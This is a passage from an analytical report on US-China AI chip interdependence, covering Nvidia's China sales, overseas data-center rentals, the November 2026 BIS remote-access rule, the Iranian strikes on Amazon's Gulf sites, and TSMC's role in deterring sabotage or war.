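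Beijing's conduct in 2026 favors Amodei's side. Washington offered the H200 and Chinese companies wanted it, but the Chinese government held most of the chips at the border and told companies to buy domestic ones. It is hard to make a country dependent on a product that its government won't let in. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's strategy to a drug dealer's, which is to hook the customer and then use the power this gives. Avoiding that dependence would be a reason for Beijing to refuse the chips.

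US export controls may themselves have taught Beijing to refuse Nvidia's chips, as Huang's supporters could argue. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told The Straits Times that China had learned not to depend on the goodwill of individual American executives. But China had a semiconductor industrial policy well before 2022, and Washington had restricted Huawei since 2019. Nobody can say how much Beijing would have let Nvidia sell without the 2022 controls.

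The chip shortage further weakens Huang's argument, at least for now. He assumes that an H200 sold in China takes a sale from Huawei. But when a foundry is full and customers wait a year, Huawei sells its chips anyway, and the H200 adds to China's computing power. If Chinese factories expand enough to meet demand, imported chips could start to displace domestic ones.

Selling chips makes Chinese developers need Nvidia much more than it makes Nvidia need them. Their purchases of licensed Hopper chips were about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue even in the quarter to October 2026. So if Huang's policy succeeded, it would mainly give China a reason not to damage Nvidia. The American government would have less reason not to attack a Chinese data center, because Nvidia would lose only a modest amount of future orders and could probably make up much of the loss elsewhere.

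### Exposure in each direction

Nvidia's licensed accelerator sales to China have fallen from $2.4 billion in a quarter to none, and its sales forecast includes none. The change is small relative to its total revenue, which was $115.8 billion in the same quarter. An American attack on Chinese AI could reduce Nvidia's future orders only if Washington and Beijing would otherwise have let the trade restart. Huang may still want it to restart, but Nvidia's board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls, and the Senate committee that questioned him wants tighter rules. AMD is similarly exposed because some of the licenses cover its chips.

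Nvidia's other sales in China continue. Nvidia now reports everything outside data centers, including gaming and automotive chips, as one segment called Edge Computing (Our World in Data, 2026). The segment brought in about $8.2 billion worldwide in the quarter to October. If Chinese customers bought 10 to 20 percent of that, close to their share of Nvidia's total revenue in recent years, they spent about $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion.

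An attack on an AI developer would put almost none of this money at risk, because Chinese gamers would still want graphics cards after a training run failed. Beijing might ban the cards in response, but that would be retaliation rather than a direct effect of the attack. Nvidia may also still sell networking equipment for Chinese data centers, since its forecasts exclude only "compute" revenue from China. Those sales would be more exposed, because an attacker might destroy the data centers that need the equipment.

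Huawei, Cambricon and the other Chinese designers sell almost no accelerators to American data centers, so a Chinese attack that destroyed a large American site would barely reduce their orders.

Until November, Chinese buyers could have lost access to new Nvidia chips if an attack had destroyed hundreds of thousands of accelerators in the United States. The January rule allowed exports only if they didn't reduce the supply for American customers, and it capped shipments to China at half of American shipments. The owner of the destroyed chips would have rushed to replace them, and Washington could have cited the shortage as grounds to refuse new licenses for China. Nvidia has now stopped shipping to China, so Chinese buyers have much less to lose from such an attack.

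Chinese developers would lose more from an attack on Nvidia than from one on an American data center. They train on Nvidia's chips and rely on its software, so a long disruption could deprive them of updates and fixes. But their existing chips would keep running, and developers that move their work to Ascend have less to lose.

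## Trace the data centers: who owns the building and who rents it

Nvidia has little left to lose once a customer has paid for its chips. The company that rents those chips out has more at stake, because it earns money only while they run. Chinese developers rent much of their computing power from data centers outside China, and one site can involve companies from several countries.

### What each company loses when a site stops

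Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data center building in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A Singaporean cloud company has filled it with Nvidia servers, financed partly by a loan from banks in several countries, and rents the computing power to a Chinese developer. The site has no single nationality, and each company would lose something different in an attack.

| Company | If the power fails for three weeks | If a fire destroys the servers |
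|---|---|---|
| Malaysian owner of the building | Some rent, depending on the contract | Rent until it repairs the building |
| Singaporean cloud company | Three weeks of income | The servers and the income, while it still owes the loan |
| Banks | Probably nothing | Part of the loan, if the cloud company can't repay it |
| Chinese developer | Three weeks of computing | Its computing until it finds another supplier |
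| Nvidia | Nothing | Nothing, and it may sell replacements |

An American attack on this site would cost American companies nothing unless one of the banks was American or an American firm rented some of the servers. Malaysian and Singaporean companies would bear most of the losses, which wouldn't count as blowback. But Malaysia would surely object to an attack on its territory, so the United States would lose standing.

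The losses also depend on how much the attacker disrupts. If it deleted only the Chinese developer's work and left the machines running, the developer would probably keep paying rent while it redid the work, and nobody else in the table would lose anything.

Real arrangements are just as mixed. Damac, a data center operator from Dubai, provides infrastructure in Malaysia for Alibaba's Nvidia computing, according to a person quoted in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that had about $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of 2026, rents Nvidia chips to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, another Singaporean company, serves Chinese firms from sites in Malaysia and elsewhere, and that American officials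 suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

### How much computing Chinese firms rent abroad

Overseas data centers supply roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research told The Straits Times. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the share at 24 percent for the end of 2026 and estimated that smuggled chips provide another 22 percent. If Wang left smuggled chips out of the total, the Institute's comparable figure for the rented share would be 24 / 78, or about 31 percent, close to Wang's.

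The Institute measures this computing in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a mix of chips in computing power. In October 2026 it projected that Chinese firms would have access to about one million H100 equivalents abroad at the end of the year and 2.8 million a year later. By then rented computing would make up 31 percent of China's total, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report. Dividing each amount by its share implies that China's total would rise from about 4.2 million to 9 million. Rented computing would nearly triple, while the rest of China's computing would roughly double.

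On the same estimate, about three-quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, which would be some 750,000 H100 equivalents. Malaysia, the main hub, is on good terms with Beijing and has a large Chinese-speaking population and fairly cheap electricity. Sixteen of its 27 new data centers are in Johor, where ByteDance rents capacity. Chinese firms also rent in richer countries. Miller writes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that Tencent reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract with a data center in Japan, and that ByteDance and Alibaba have reportedly trained models overseas.

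To stop a leading Chinese training run, a government might therefore have to attack a building in Malaysia or Japan. An American attack in Japan is hard to imagine because the two countries are allies.

### How the November 2026 rule works

Renting advanced chips to Chinese companies had long been a gray area in American law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to these rentals. The Senate had not passed it when the bureau acted on its own.

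BIS released its rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. The rule doesn't ban renting outright. It works through the chips, in five steps:

1. **Identify the data center.** It can be anywhere outside the United States, if it uses advanced accelerators that American export controls cover.
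2. **Identify the customers.** The rule counts companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.
3. **Add up the computing power they can use.** The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure explained below.
4. **Include linked sites and middlemen.** Separate data centers count as one if they share work over a network. Computing rented by a Singaporean company also counts if the company uses it to train a model for a Chinese one.
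5. **Get a license if the total is over the limit.** The requirement applies to whoever ships chips to the site and also to an operator that already has them and starts using them this way.

A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 units, so it takes 758 H100s to pass 12 million. With Nvidia's newer B200, 334 chips are enough, according to calculations in the National Law Review (2026).

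This is a low limit for companies that together rent about a million H100 equivalents. A Chinese developer with 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 at a linked site in Singapore would exceed it. The Biden administration's unenforced worldwide rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much each year without a license.

Chip sellers have to check their customers' customers. If a data center operator won't say who rents from it, BIS presumes the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the checks must cover control as well as ownership, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule just by renting through a firm it controls.

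**Existing arrangements.** Operators that were already providing "significant" computing power to Chinese firms have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. Without one, they must stop or risk penalties that could include fines, criminal charges or trade blacklisting. BIS will decide applications case by case, but Mint reports that operators in Southeast Asia expect licenses to be hard to get.

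The limit doesn't apply if the supplier reports the arrangement and the computing is used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify. The rule also doesn't cover chips in the United States, because they haven't been exported.

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover the limit on serving Chinese customers. An American cloud company could therefore bring advanced chips into Malaysia without a license but would still need one to rent more than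 the equivalent of 758 H100s to Alibaba.

### What is still uncertain

The rule's legal basis is doubtful. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate rentals. An operator could argue in court that the bureau has claimed a power Congress hadn't given it.

BIS also says that some rentals were already illegal. Since 2023 American rules have restricted exporting advanced chips "for" a Chinese company, and the bureau now interprets this to include chips in a foreign data center if a Chinese company uses more than half of the center's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Many operators built their businesses on the earlier advice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims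 about past arrangements contestable.

Operators don't know exactly which contracts they must license by February. The rule doesn't define "significant" computing, although A&O Shearman considers it reasonable to expect that anything above the 12 million limit would count (*BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). It is also unclear how BIS will treat ByteDance and Alibaba, which both run recommendation systems and develop advanced models. To qualify for the exemption, they would have to show that they use the rented chips only for commercial work.

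Enforcement will probably matter more than any of these questions. BIS had only eight export-control officers at foreign posts in 2025, one of them in Southeast Asia. It expects to have 20 worldwide by the end of 2026 and is adding officers in Malaysia and Thailand. Officers can be deceived even when they visit. According to an American indictment, a company showed an officer dummy servers carrying stickers from the real ones in December 2025. The indictment alleges that the company sent at least $510 million of servers to China. Industry officials told Mint that some small operators with only Chinese customers may now find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to look for new tenants.

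### What the rule does to shared tenancy

If operators comply, Chinese and American developers will share fewer buildings abroad. Operators that lose Chinese customers need large replacements, and James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, thinks only American firms have enough demand. Aolani signed the San Francisco company FriendliAI in September and wants American companies to make up at least 70 percent of its customers by mid-2027. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, because the rule adds up linked sites. This separation would also make an attack on a Chinese tenant less likely to interrupt an American tenant's work.

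Chinese and American customers could share more data centers for a while before they separate. If Aolani gets a license to keep ByteDance as a customer while it recruits American ones, both may use the same buildings, and an American attack could hurt both. Once the Chinese tenants left, the United States would have no Chinese training run to attack there.

The change matters more for Chinese decisions. Suppose China considered disabling data centers in Johor because American developers had started to use them. In early 2026, such an attack could have stopped ByteDance's and Alibaba's work there. If the two companies have moved out by 2027, an attack then would hurt Chinese firms much less and American firms more. China would still have other reasons to hold back, including its good relations with Malaysia.

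The rule also gives Washington a way to stop a Chinese training run in Malaysia by refusing the operator a license rather than attacking the data center. Some operators expected this and wrote contracts that let them end service if American export rules changed. The rule probably makes American sabotage in Southeast Asia less likely, because an attack would gain the United States little more than a refusal would and harm it much more.

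The United States can't shut down a data center inside China by refusing a license, so training runs that move back to China from Malaysia will be harder for Washington to stop by legal means. An attack on those runs will also do less harm to companies outside China. Most of the runs can't move quickly, though, because China is short of chips.

Some shared tenancy will continue under the rule. Chinese firms can still rent less than the limit at any site or group of linked sites without a license, and ByteDance may be able to keep running TikTok's recommendations in Malaysia under the exemption. Attacking a building used only for those recommendations would interrupt an entertainment app without delaying a Chinese model.

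Chinese firms might also rent inside the United States. In a May analysis of the proposed law, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that restricting only foreign data centers would push Chinese firms toward American ones. If a Chinese developer rented from a data center in Virginia, China would have a reason not to attack that building, but the arrangement would not restrain the US government, which could order the American owner to end the contract. Congress could also close this route, since the House bill covers rentals both in the United States and abroad.

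### How Chinese firms and host countries responded

Chinese companies said the rule would slow them down. "It sets everyone back in China," Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on November 18. He expected the next versions of the company's Hunyuan model to take longer to train. Alibaba's chief executive said a day later that the company might reduce its long-term target for building data centers. These companies can fall back on data centers they own. Smaller developers such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent from competitors at home, according to Benjamin Ho of Maybank, so more of China's AI work may end up with a few large companies.

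Suppliers and lenders reacted before BIS had decided any license applications. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance. Ho said that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. Damac gave up a deposit to cancel a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia, four days after announcing the deal and one day after the rule took effect. It gave no public reason, so the link to the rule is likely but unconfirmed.

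China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries and threatened countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry made a similar complaint. Neither ministry said what the countermeasures would be. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that he and others would rather treat the curbs as a chance to develop Chinese technology. If Beijing agrees, it may not try hard to regain access to the rented computing.

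Host countries are in a difficult position because they want both Chinese tenants and American chips. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centers in Malaysia and neighboring countries, much of it for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might restrict imports from them, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Malaysia had already begun to tighten its oversight. In the week before the rule, its trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

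### Clouds inside the rival's territory

Amazon and Microsoft have also long sold cloud services in China through local partners, because Chinese rules don't let a foreign company run a public cloud alone. Sinnet operates Amazon's Beijing region and bought physical equipment for it from Amazon in 2017. NWCD operates Amazon's Ningxia region, and 21Vianet operates Microsoft's Azure in China. These services run separately from the global networks, and customers need separate accounts to use them.

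If an American attack shut down the Beijing region, Amazon might lose income from its partner, Sinnet, but Sinnet would bear the damage to the equipment. The customers could lose more, and some of them are foreign. An American retailer might keep its Chinese customers' records in the Beijing region, partly because Chinese law restricts sending such data abroad. If the region failed, the retailer's Chinese shops might be unable to take orders. Separating the two countries' AI chips has not removed this dependence.

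An attack on a Chinese AI developer would rarely reach that retailer, though. American law keeps the most advanced accelerators out of mainland China, so Amazon's and Microsoft's partners are unlikely to host a leading Chinese training run. The retailer would be at risk if the attacker disabled something larger, such as the power supply to a district of Beijing.

Chinese cloud companies also operate abroad. Alibaba Cloud has six data centers in Malaysia, three in Johor and three around Kuala Lumpur. Their customers could include local businesses with no connection to AI. Cory (2026) told a US congressional commission in *Nigel Cory Testimony* that Chinese platforms account for about half of online retail sales across the main Southeast Asian economies, and that Chinese firms have built undersea cables and data centers in the region. An American attack on Alibaba's Malaysian sites might therefore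 halt business at shops in Malaysia and Indonesia but would affect few American firms.

Foreign firms may depend less on Chinese clouds for AI than for ordinary computing. Much of Alibaba Cloud's AI revenue comes from China, according to a consultant quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. The newsletter writer kdwalmsley, in *"Experts" wrong again*, claims that start-ups across Asia are renting spare capacity in China because their own countries lack data centers and American ones cost too much. By his figures, data takes about 33 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shantou, in southern China, and back, which is fast enough for a chatbot. He doesn't show how many companies do this, and his newsletter is weak evidence on its own. If the practice grows, an attack on a data center in southern China will hurt more firms in Southeast Asia.

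China's exposure to American clouds is probably much larger. Many Chinese merchants sell to Americans and Europeans through Amazon's online store, which runs on Amazon's own cloud. A Chinese attack that took down several of the cloud's American regions could stop those merchants' sales, while an attack that only halted an American developer's training run in a building used for nothing else would not.

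### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Iran's strikes on Amazon in March 2026 are the clearest example of an attack on one company's buildings harming many others. On March 1, during the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures, and water damage from putting out fires.

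Amazon divides each cloud region into zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers who spread their work over several zones can keep running if one fails. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates region, so some services that could have run with one zone missing also failed. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world, which is slow for a company that hasn't prepared for it and may be impossible for a bank that must keep its records in the country.

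The customers that reported problems included Careem, a ride and delivery app from Dubai; Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank; the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay; and Snowflake, an American company that stores and analyzes data for other businesses. Amazon, which is also American, owned the buildings. Most of these customers were Gulf companies that rented space there, and they lost service because of a war between other countries.

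The strikes probably did almost no direct harm to Iranian companies, few of which were tenants because American sanctions stop Amazon from selling most services to customers in Iran. Like North Korea in Nye's account, Iran had little to lose. It was also already at war, so even a larger loss might not have changed its decision. The case is good evidence that harm spreads through shared buildings, but it does little to show whether the prospect of such harm restrains a government.

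The result would have been different if China had attacked the same buildings. Many Chinese companies trade through Dubai and use Emirati banks, so Chinese traders might have had payments delayed even if no Chinese company rented a server from Amazon. An attack on a building can harm the attacker through the customers of the building's tenants, who are much harder to identify than the tenants.

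## Trace the factories and parts: Taiwan, memory and Chinese components

A company that loses its accelerators in an attack can't resume work at the same scale until it finds replacements. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes nearly all American-designed accelerators, and SMIC, on the Chinese mainland, now makes Huawei's. The two supply lines are more separate than they were in 2020, but SMIC still uses Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and American data centers still need Chinese parts. These ties matter a great deal in an attack on a factory or a war over Taiwan, but much less in an attack on a data center.

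### How an American accelerator is made

An Nvidia H200 goes through four stages:

1. **Fabrication.** TSMC prints Nvidia's design onto wafers, which are discs of silicon that hold many copies of a chip, and cuts each wafer into separate chips called dies.
2. **Memory.** Another company makes the high-bandwidth memory, the stacks that sit beside the die and limit how fast it can work. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.
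3. **Packaging.** TSMC mounts the die and the memory side by side on one base so that they can exchange data quickly. It does most of this work in Taiwan.
4. **Assembly.** Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, build the finished accelerators into servers.

Switching to another American chip designer doesn't end dependence on Taiwan. TSMC also makes the accelerators that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design, as Ben Thompson notes in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*.

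Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's factory capacity for chips below 10 nanometers in 2019, and South Korea had the other 8 percent, according to the most familiar estimate, which the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, published with BCG in 2021. Nanometer figures are now labels for generations of chips, and lower numbers mean newer ones. Taiwan's share has fallen since 2019 because TSMC has started production in Arizona, but Taiwan will probably keep most of the capacity for years. TSMC is building 20 factories, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026).

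AI now accounts for much of those factories' revenue. High-performance computing, which includes accelerators, made up 68 percent of TSMC's $46.7 billion revenue in the quarter to September 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026).

### What TSMC makes in Arizona

TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on ten factories, two packaging plants and a research center around Phoenix. Only one of the factories is producing chips. President Trump attended the groundbreaking for the fifth on December 4, 2026.

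| Arizona factory | Generation | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nanometers | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nanometers | Building finished, production planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nanometers and below | Equipment due from September 2027, production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Not yet in production | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
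| Fifth | Not yet in production | Ground broken in December 2026 |

The dates come from *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (The Korea Times, 2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) and *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (Trading Center, 2026).

The first factory can make dies for the H200 and for Blackwell, the generation after it, but not for Rubin, which needs the 3-nanometer process. Much of its known output consists of chips other than AI accelerators. AMD's chief executive said at the groundbreaking that the company had shipped millions of server processors made there, and Apple's Tim Cook expected more than 100 million Apple chips from Arizona in 2026.

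Packaging is a further weakness because, in January 2026, chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan to be packaged and tested, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. If a war closed Taiwan's factories now, Arizona would keep producing dies, but Nvidia would struggle to turn most of them into accelerators. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) notes that TSMC's later Arizona buildings still need construction, equipment and skilled workers before they produce anything.

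TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2025 that the finished Arizona campus would hold about 30 percent of the company's newest capacity, at 2 nanometers and below, so most would still be elsewhere. TSMC has since expanded its Arizona plans, and the share may end up higher.

### How Huawei gets its chips

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when American rules began requiring a license to do so. But in October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. TSMC had reportedly made such dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied doing business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million TSMC dies through intermediaries.

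A year after its first discovery, TechInsights also found TSMC dies in samples of the newer Ascend 910C, along with high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. SK Hynix said it had ended all dealings with Huawei in 2020. The US restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese companies had stocked up before then.

Huawei depended on Taiwan in 2023 and 2024, when it was still receiving Taiwanese dies, but the presence of those dies in its chips doesn't show that it still does. Each 910C contains two dies, so two million dies are enough for at most a million accelerators. If those dies are already in Huawei's warehouses or its customers' servers, destroying TSMC would not take them away, so they give China little reason to protect TSMC today.

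Huawei has been replacing both parts. SMIC makes its newer dies, and Huawei said in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 series would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design. Washington has also made the earlier route harder to reuse. Foundries must already presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-center chip unless they can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways foundries can rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Packaging companies face the same limits.

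SMIC can't fully replace TSMC yet. It has almost no spare capacity, and its most advanced process is about 7 nanometers, several generations behind TSMC's. With a less advanced process, Huawei needs more silicon, and usually more electricity, for the same computing.

### The machines that both foundries need

Chip factories draw circuits with light, a step called lithography. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that produce it. According to Stratechery's *Chips and China*, each machine has more than 100,000 parts. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf make the mirrors and lasers, respectively.

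China can't buy these machines. SMIC uses ASML's older ones, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometers. To draw finer lines, it exposes the same layer up to four times. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the factory tends to produce fewer working chips. Thompson judged in early 2025 that SMIC wouldn't progress much beyond 7 nanometers until a Chinese company built an extreme ultraviolet machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a working prototype, but it had not yet produced usable chips. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

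Besides lithography machines, chip factories need machines that deposit and etch the layers of a chip. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make these. SMIC's 7-nanometer process depends almost completely on Western equipment, according to Stratechery.

**What an attack on SMIC would cost American firms.** Chip toolmakers earn a lot in China, where Lam Research got about a third of its revenue in the year to June 2025. If an attack damaged SMIC's machines, SMIC would want new ones, and the toolmakers could gain orders if their governments allowed the sales. They would lose business only if SMIC closed the lines or switched to Chinese equipment.

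SMIC's American customers, which supplied about an eighth of its revenue in early 2025, are more exposed because they would stop receiving chips. Most of them probably buy older, simpler chips, so an operation that stopped only the 7-nanometer lines would not affect them. Cutting the power to a whole SMIC site might affect them if the site made both kinds.

Washington can also constrain SMIC without sabotage. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told The Straits Times that the law could tighten China's manufacturing bottleneck. Like the November rule on rented computing, it would give the United States a legal, though slower, way to achieve some of what an attack might. The toolmakers would lose their Chinese sales and have no replacement orders.

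### Attacks on data centers leave the foundries running

The transmission test showed that halting one training run leaves the foundries working, so the two countries' shared need for Taiwan doesn't deter that kind of attack. Other attacks have wider effects.

| Event | Effect on American firms | Effect on Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| American sabotage halts one training run in China | No loss of chip supply | The developer loses time |
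| A Chinese attack destroys one large American data center | The owner needs new chips, and TSMC's other customers wait a little longer | Almost no loss of chip supply |
| TSMC stops for three days, as it partly did when a virus got into its machines in 2018 | Some late deliveries | Some late phone and laptop chips |
| A war destroys Taiwan's chip factories | Loss of most new accelerators | Loss of TSMC's phone and car chips, but SMIC may keep producing |
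| American sabotage stops SMIC's advanced lines | Possible loss of tool sales | Loss of most new Huawei accelerators |

Reliance on Taiwan therefore discourages a government from striking the foundry or going to war over the island, but does little to discourage it from sabotaging a rival's computing.

**The exception is a very large loss of chips.** The victim would order replacements, and because TSMC has no spare capacity, those orders would take chips it would otherwise have made for someone else. Wei said in January 2026 that cloud companies had told him TSMC's chips were the bottleneck in building data centers, and that a new factory takes two to three years to build. In October he still saw no sign that AI demand was slowing.

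Losing one site would cause only a short delay. At an assumed $25,000 each, replacing the equivalent of 471,000 processors at Amazon's Indiana site would cost about $11.8 billion. Nvidia's revenue outside its Edge Computing segment was about $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so the order would equal about ten days of sales. If the victim went to the front of the line, every other buyer would wait about ten days longer. Destroying ten such sites would add about a hundred days, but an attack on that scale would look much more like war than sabotage.

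The wait could be longer for older chips. TSMC is converting some equipment from its 5-nanometer family, which is used to make the H200 and Blackwell, to 3 nanometers, according to TrendForce. A company that lost Blackwell servers might have to accept Rubin chips instead and wait longer for them.

Who would wait longer for chips also depends on whose chips were destroyed. If China destroyed an American site, replacing its chips would delay TSMC's other customers, most of whom are not Chinese. If the United States destroyed a site in China, Nvidia couldn't ship replacements there under present conditions, so the victim would turn to Huawei, and other Chinese buyers would wait longer. The American attack most likely to delay American buyers would be one on a large site in Malaysia that ran on Nvidia chips, because its Malaysian or Singaporean owner could order the same chips they want.

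Memory spreads the effect slightly further, because memory companies use similar wafers and equipment for accelerators, phones and laptops. A rush for replacement accelerators could therefore raise the price of ordinary memory for Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi. Losing a Korean memory factory would be much worse for those phone makers and for Nvidia.

### The argument that export controls endanger TSMC

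Ben Thompson, an American business analyst who has lived in Taipei off and on for more than two decades, thinks that separating the two countries' chip supplies makes an attack on TSMC more likely. He raised the idea in 2020 and returned to it after the October 2022 export controls. The argument goes as follows:

1. While China needs TSMC's chips, destroying the company would hurt China.
2. American controls stop leading Chinese companies from buying those chips, so they learn to work with SMIC's.
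3. The American AI industry meanwhile comes to depend on TSMC almost completely.
4. Destroying TSMC then costs China less and hurts the United States more.

In the inequality B > P + N + E, the controls lower E, the harm to China's own economy, and raise B, the gain China could expect. Thompson's version of the danger doesn't require an invasion, because missiles could destroy the factories from a distance.

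He thinks AI makes the argument stronger. China has had a reason to wait, because its military strength relative to Taiwan has grown every year. But waiting would become dangerous if the United States were about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI while China was cut off from the necessary chips. China's best move might then be to destroy TSMC soon.

Losing TSMC's older factories would add to the damage. They make cheap chips for cars, appliances and ordinary electronics, and American companies have few other places to buy them. In 2019 the United States had only 6 percent of the world's capacity for chips between 28 and 45 nanometers, while China had 19 percent and was expanding quickly. Without Taiwan's factories, American carmakers might have to buy from China.

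Thompson proposes making China depend on Taiwan again by letting Huawei and other Chinese companies order chips from TSMC and buy Nvidia's best accelerators. He would also ban sales of chipmaking equipment to China so that SMIC could not catch up. He accepts that this plan would speed up Chinese AI.

Beijing might refuse the offer, as it did with most H200s, and it has at least as much reason to distrust a supplier in Taiwan that Washington could cut off again. Thompson expected Huawei to choose TSMC's better chips if it could. That is plausible, but Beijing's treatment of Nvidia suggests that Huawei might not get to choose.

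The argument also leaves out TSMC's remaining business with Chinese companies. Customers headquartered in China supplied about 11 percent of its revenue in 2024, compared with about 70 percent from North America. The controls stop TSMC from making advanced accelerators for China but still allow many other products. In 2025, for example, Xiaomi released a phone with a 3-nanometer processor that it designed and TSMC made. Losing such chips would hurt Chinese electronics companies even if it didn't affect Chinese AI developers.

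### The silicon shield

The idea that chipmaking protects Taiwan is called the silicon shield, a phrase the journalist Craig Addison popularized around 2000. It combines the claim that China won't attack because it needs Taiwan's chips with the claim that the United States will defend Taiwan because Americans need them.

Export controls weaken China's need for TSMC but not America's, which the AI boom has greatly increased. The United States may therefore be more willing to fight for Taiwan than it was in 2018, which would raise the punishment China expects for an attack. Moving production to Arizona would eventually reduce that motive. Thompson sees some truth in President Trump's complaint that Taiwan treats TSMC as leverage to secure American protection.

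Some writers think the shield never protected Taiwan. The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan’s Semiconductors are Irrelevant* argues that TSMC gives leverage only to China, which can threaten to destroy the factories and demoralize the Taiwanese. It also argues that Beijing would not care if Taiwan destroyed them itself. The article is right that a government willing to fight over sovereignty may not care much about phone chips, but the loss could still affect its decisions, especially about when to fight.

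In ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, Eric Breckenfeld says he thinks China could destroy Taiwan's chipmaking but not own it, because TSMC's value depends on its engineers, whom an occupier would have to win over. Others still worry that China could capture the factories. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a proposal for the United States or Taiwan to threaten to destroy them if China invades. By Thompson's reasoning, that threat is now weaker, because China can't buy TSMC's best chips and so would lose less if the factories were destroyed.

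We can't tell from history whether the shield works. China hasn't invaded Taiwan since TSMC became important, but it also didn't invade in the decades before TSMC existed, when China's armed forces were much weaker.

**Wider losses from a war.** Chips are only part of what China would lose. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's output by 16.7 percent in the first year and American output by 6.7 percent. Some of China's loss in that estimate comes from lost trade with the United States and its allies, which would partly be a penalty imposed by those countries rather than a direct result of the attack. But a government that accepted such a loss would be unlikely to change its mind because of the share that came from losing TSMC's chips. Thompson himself doubted in 2022 that war was likely, because the American and Chinese economies were so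 closely connected.

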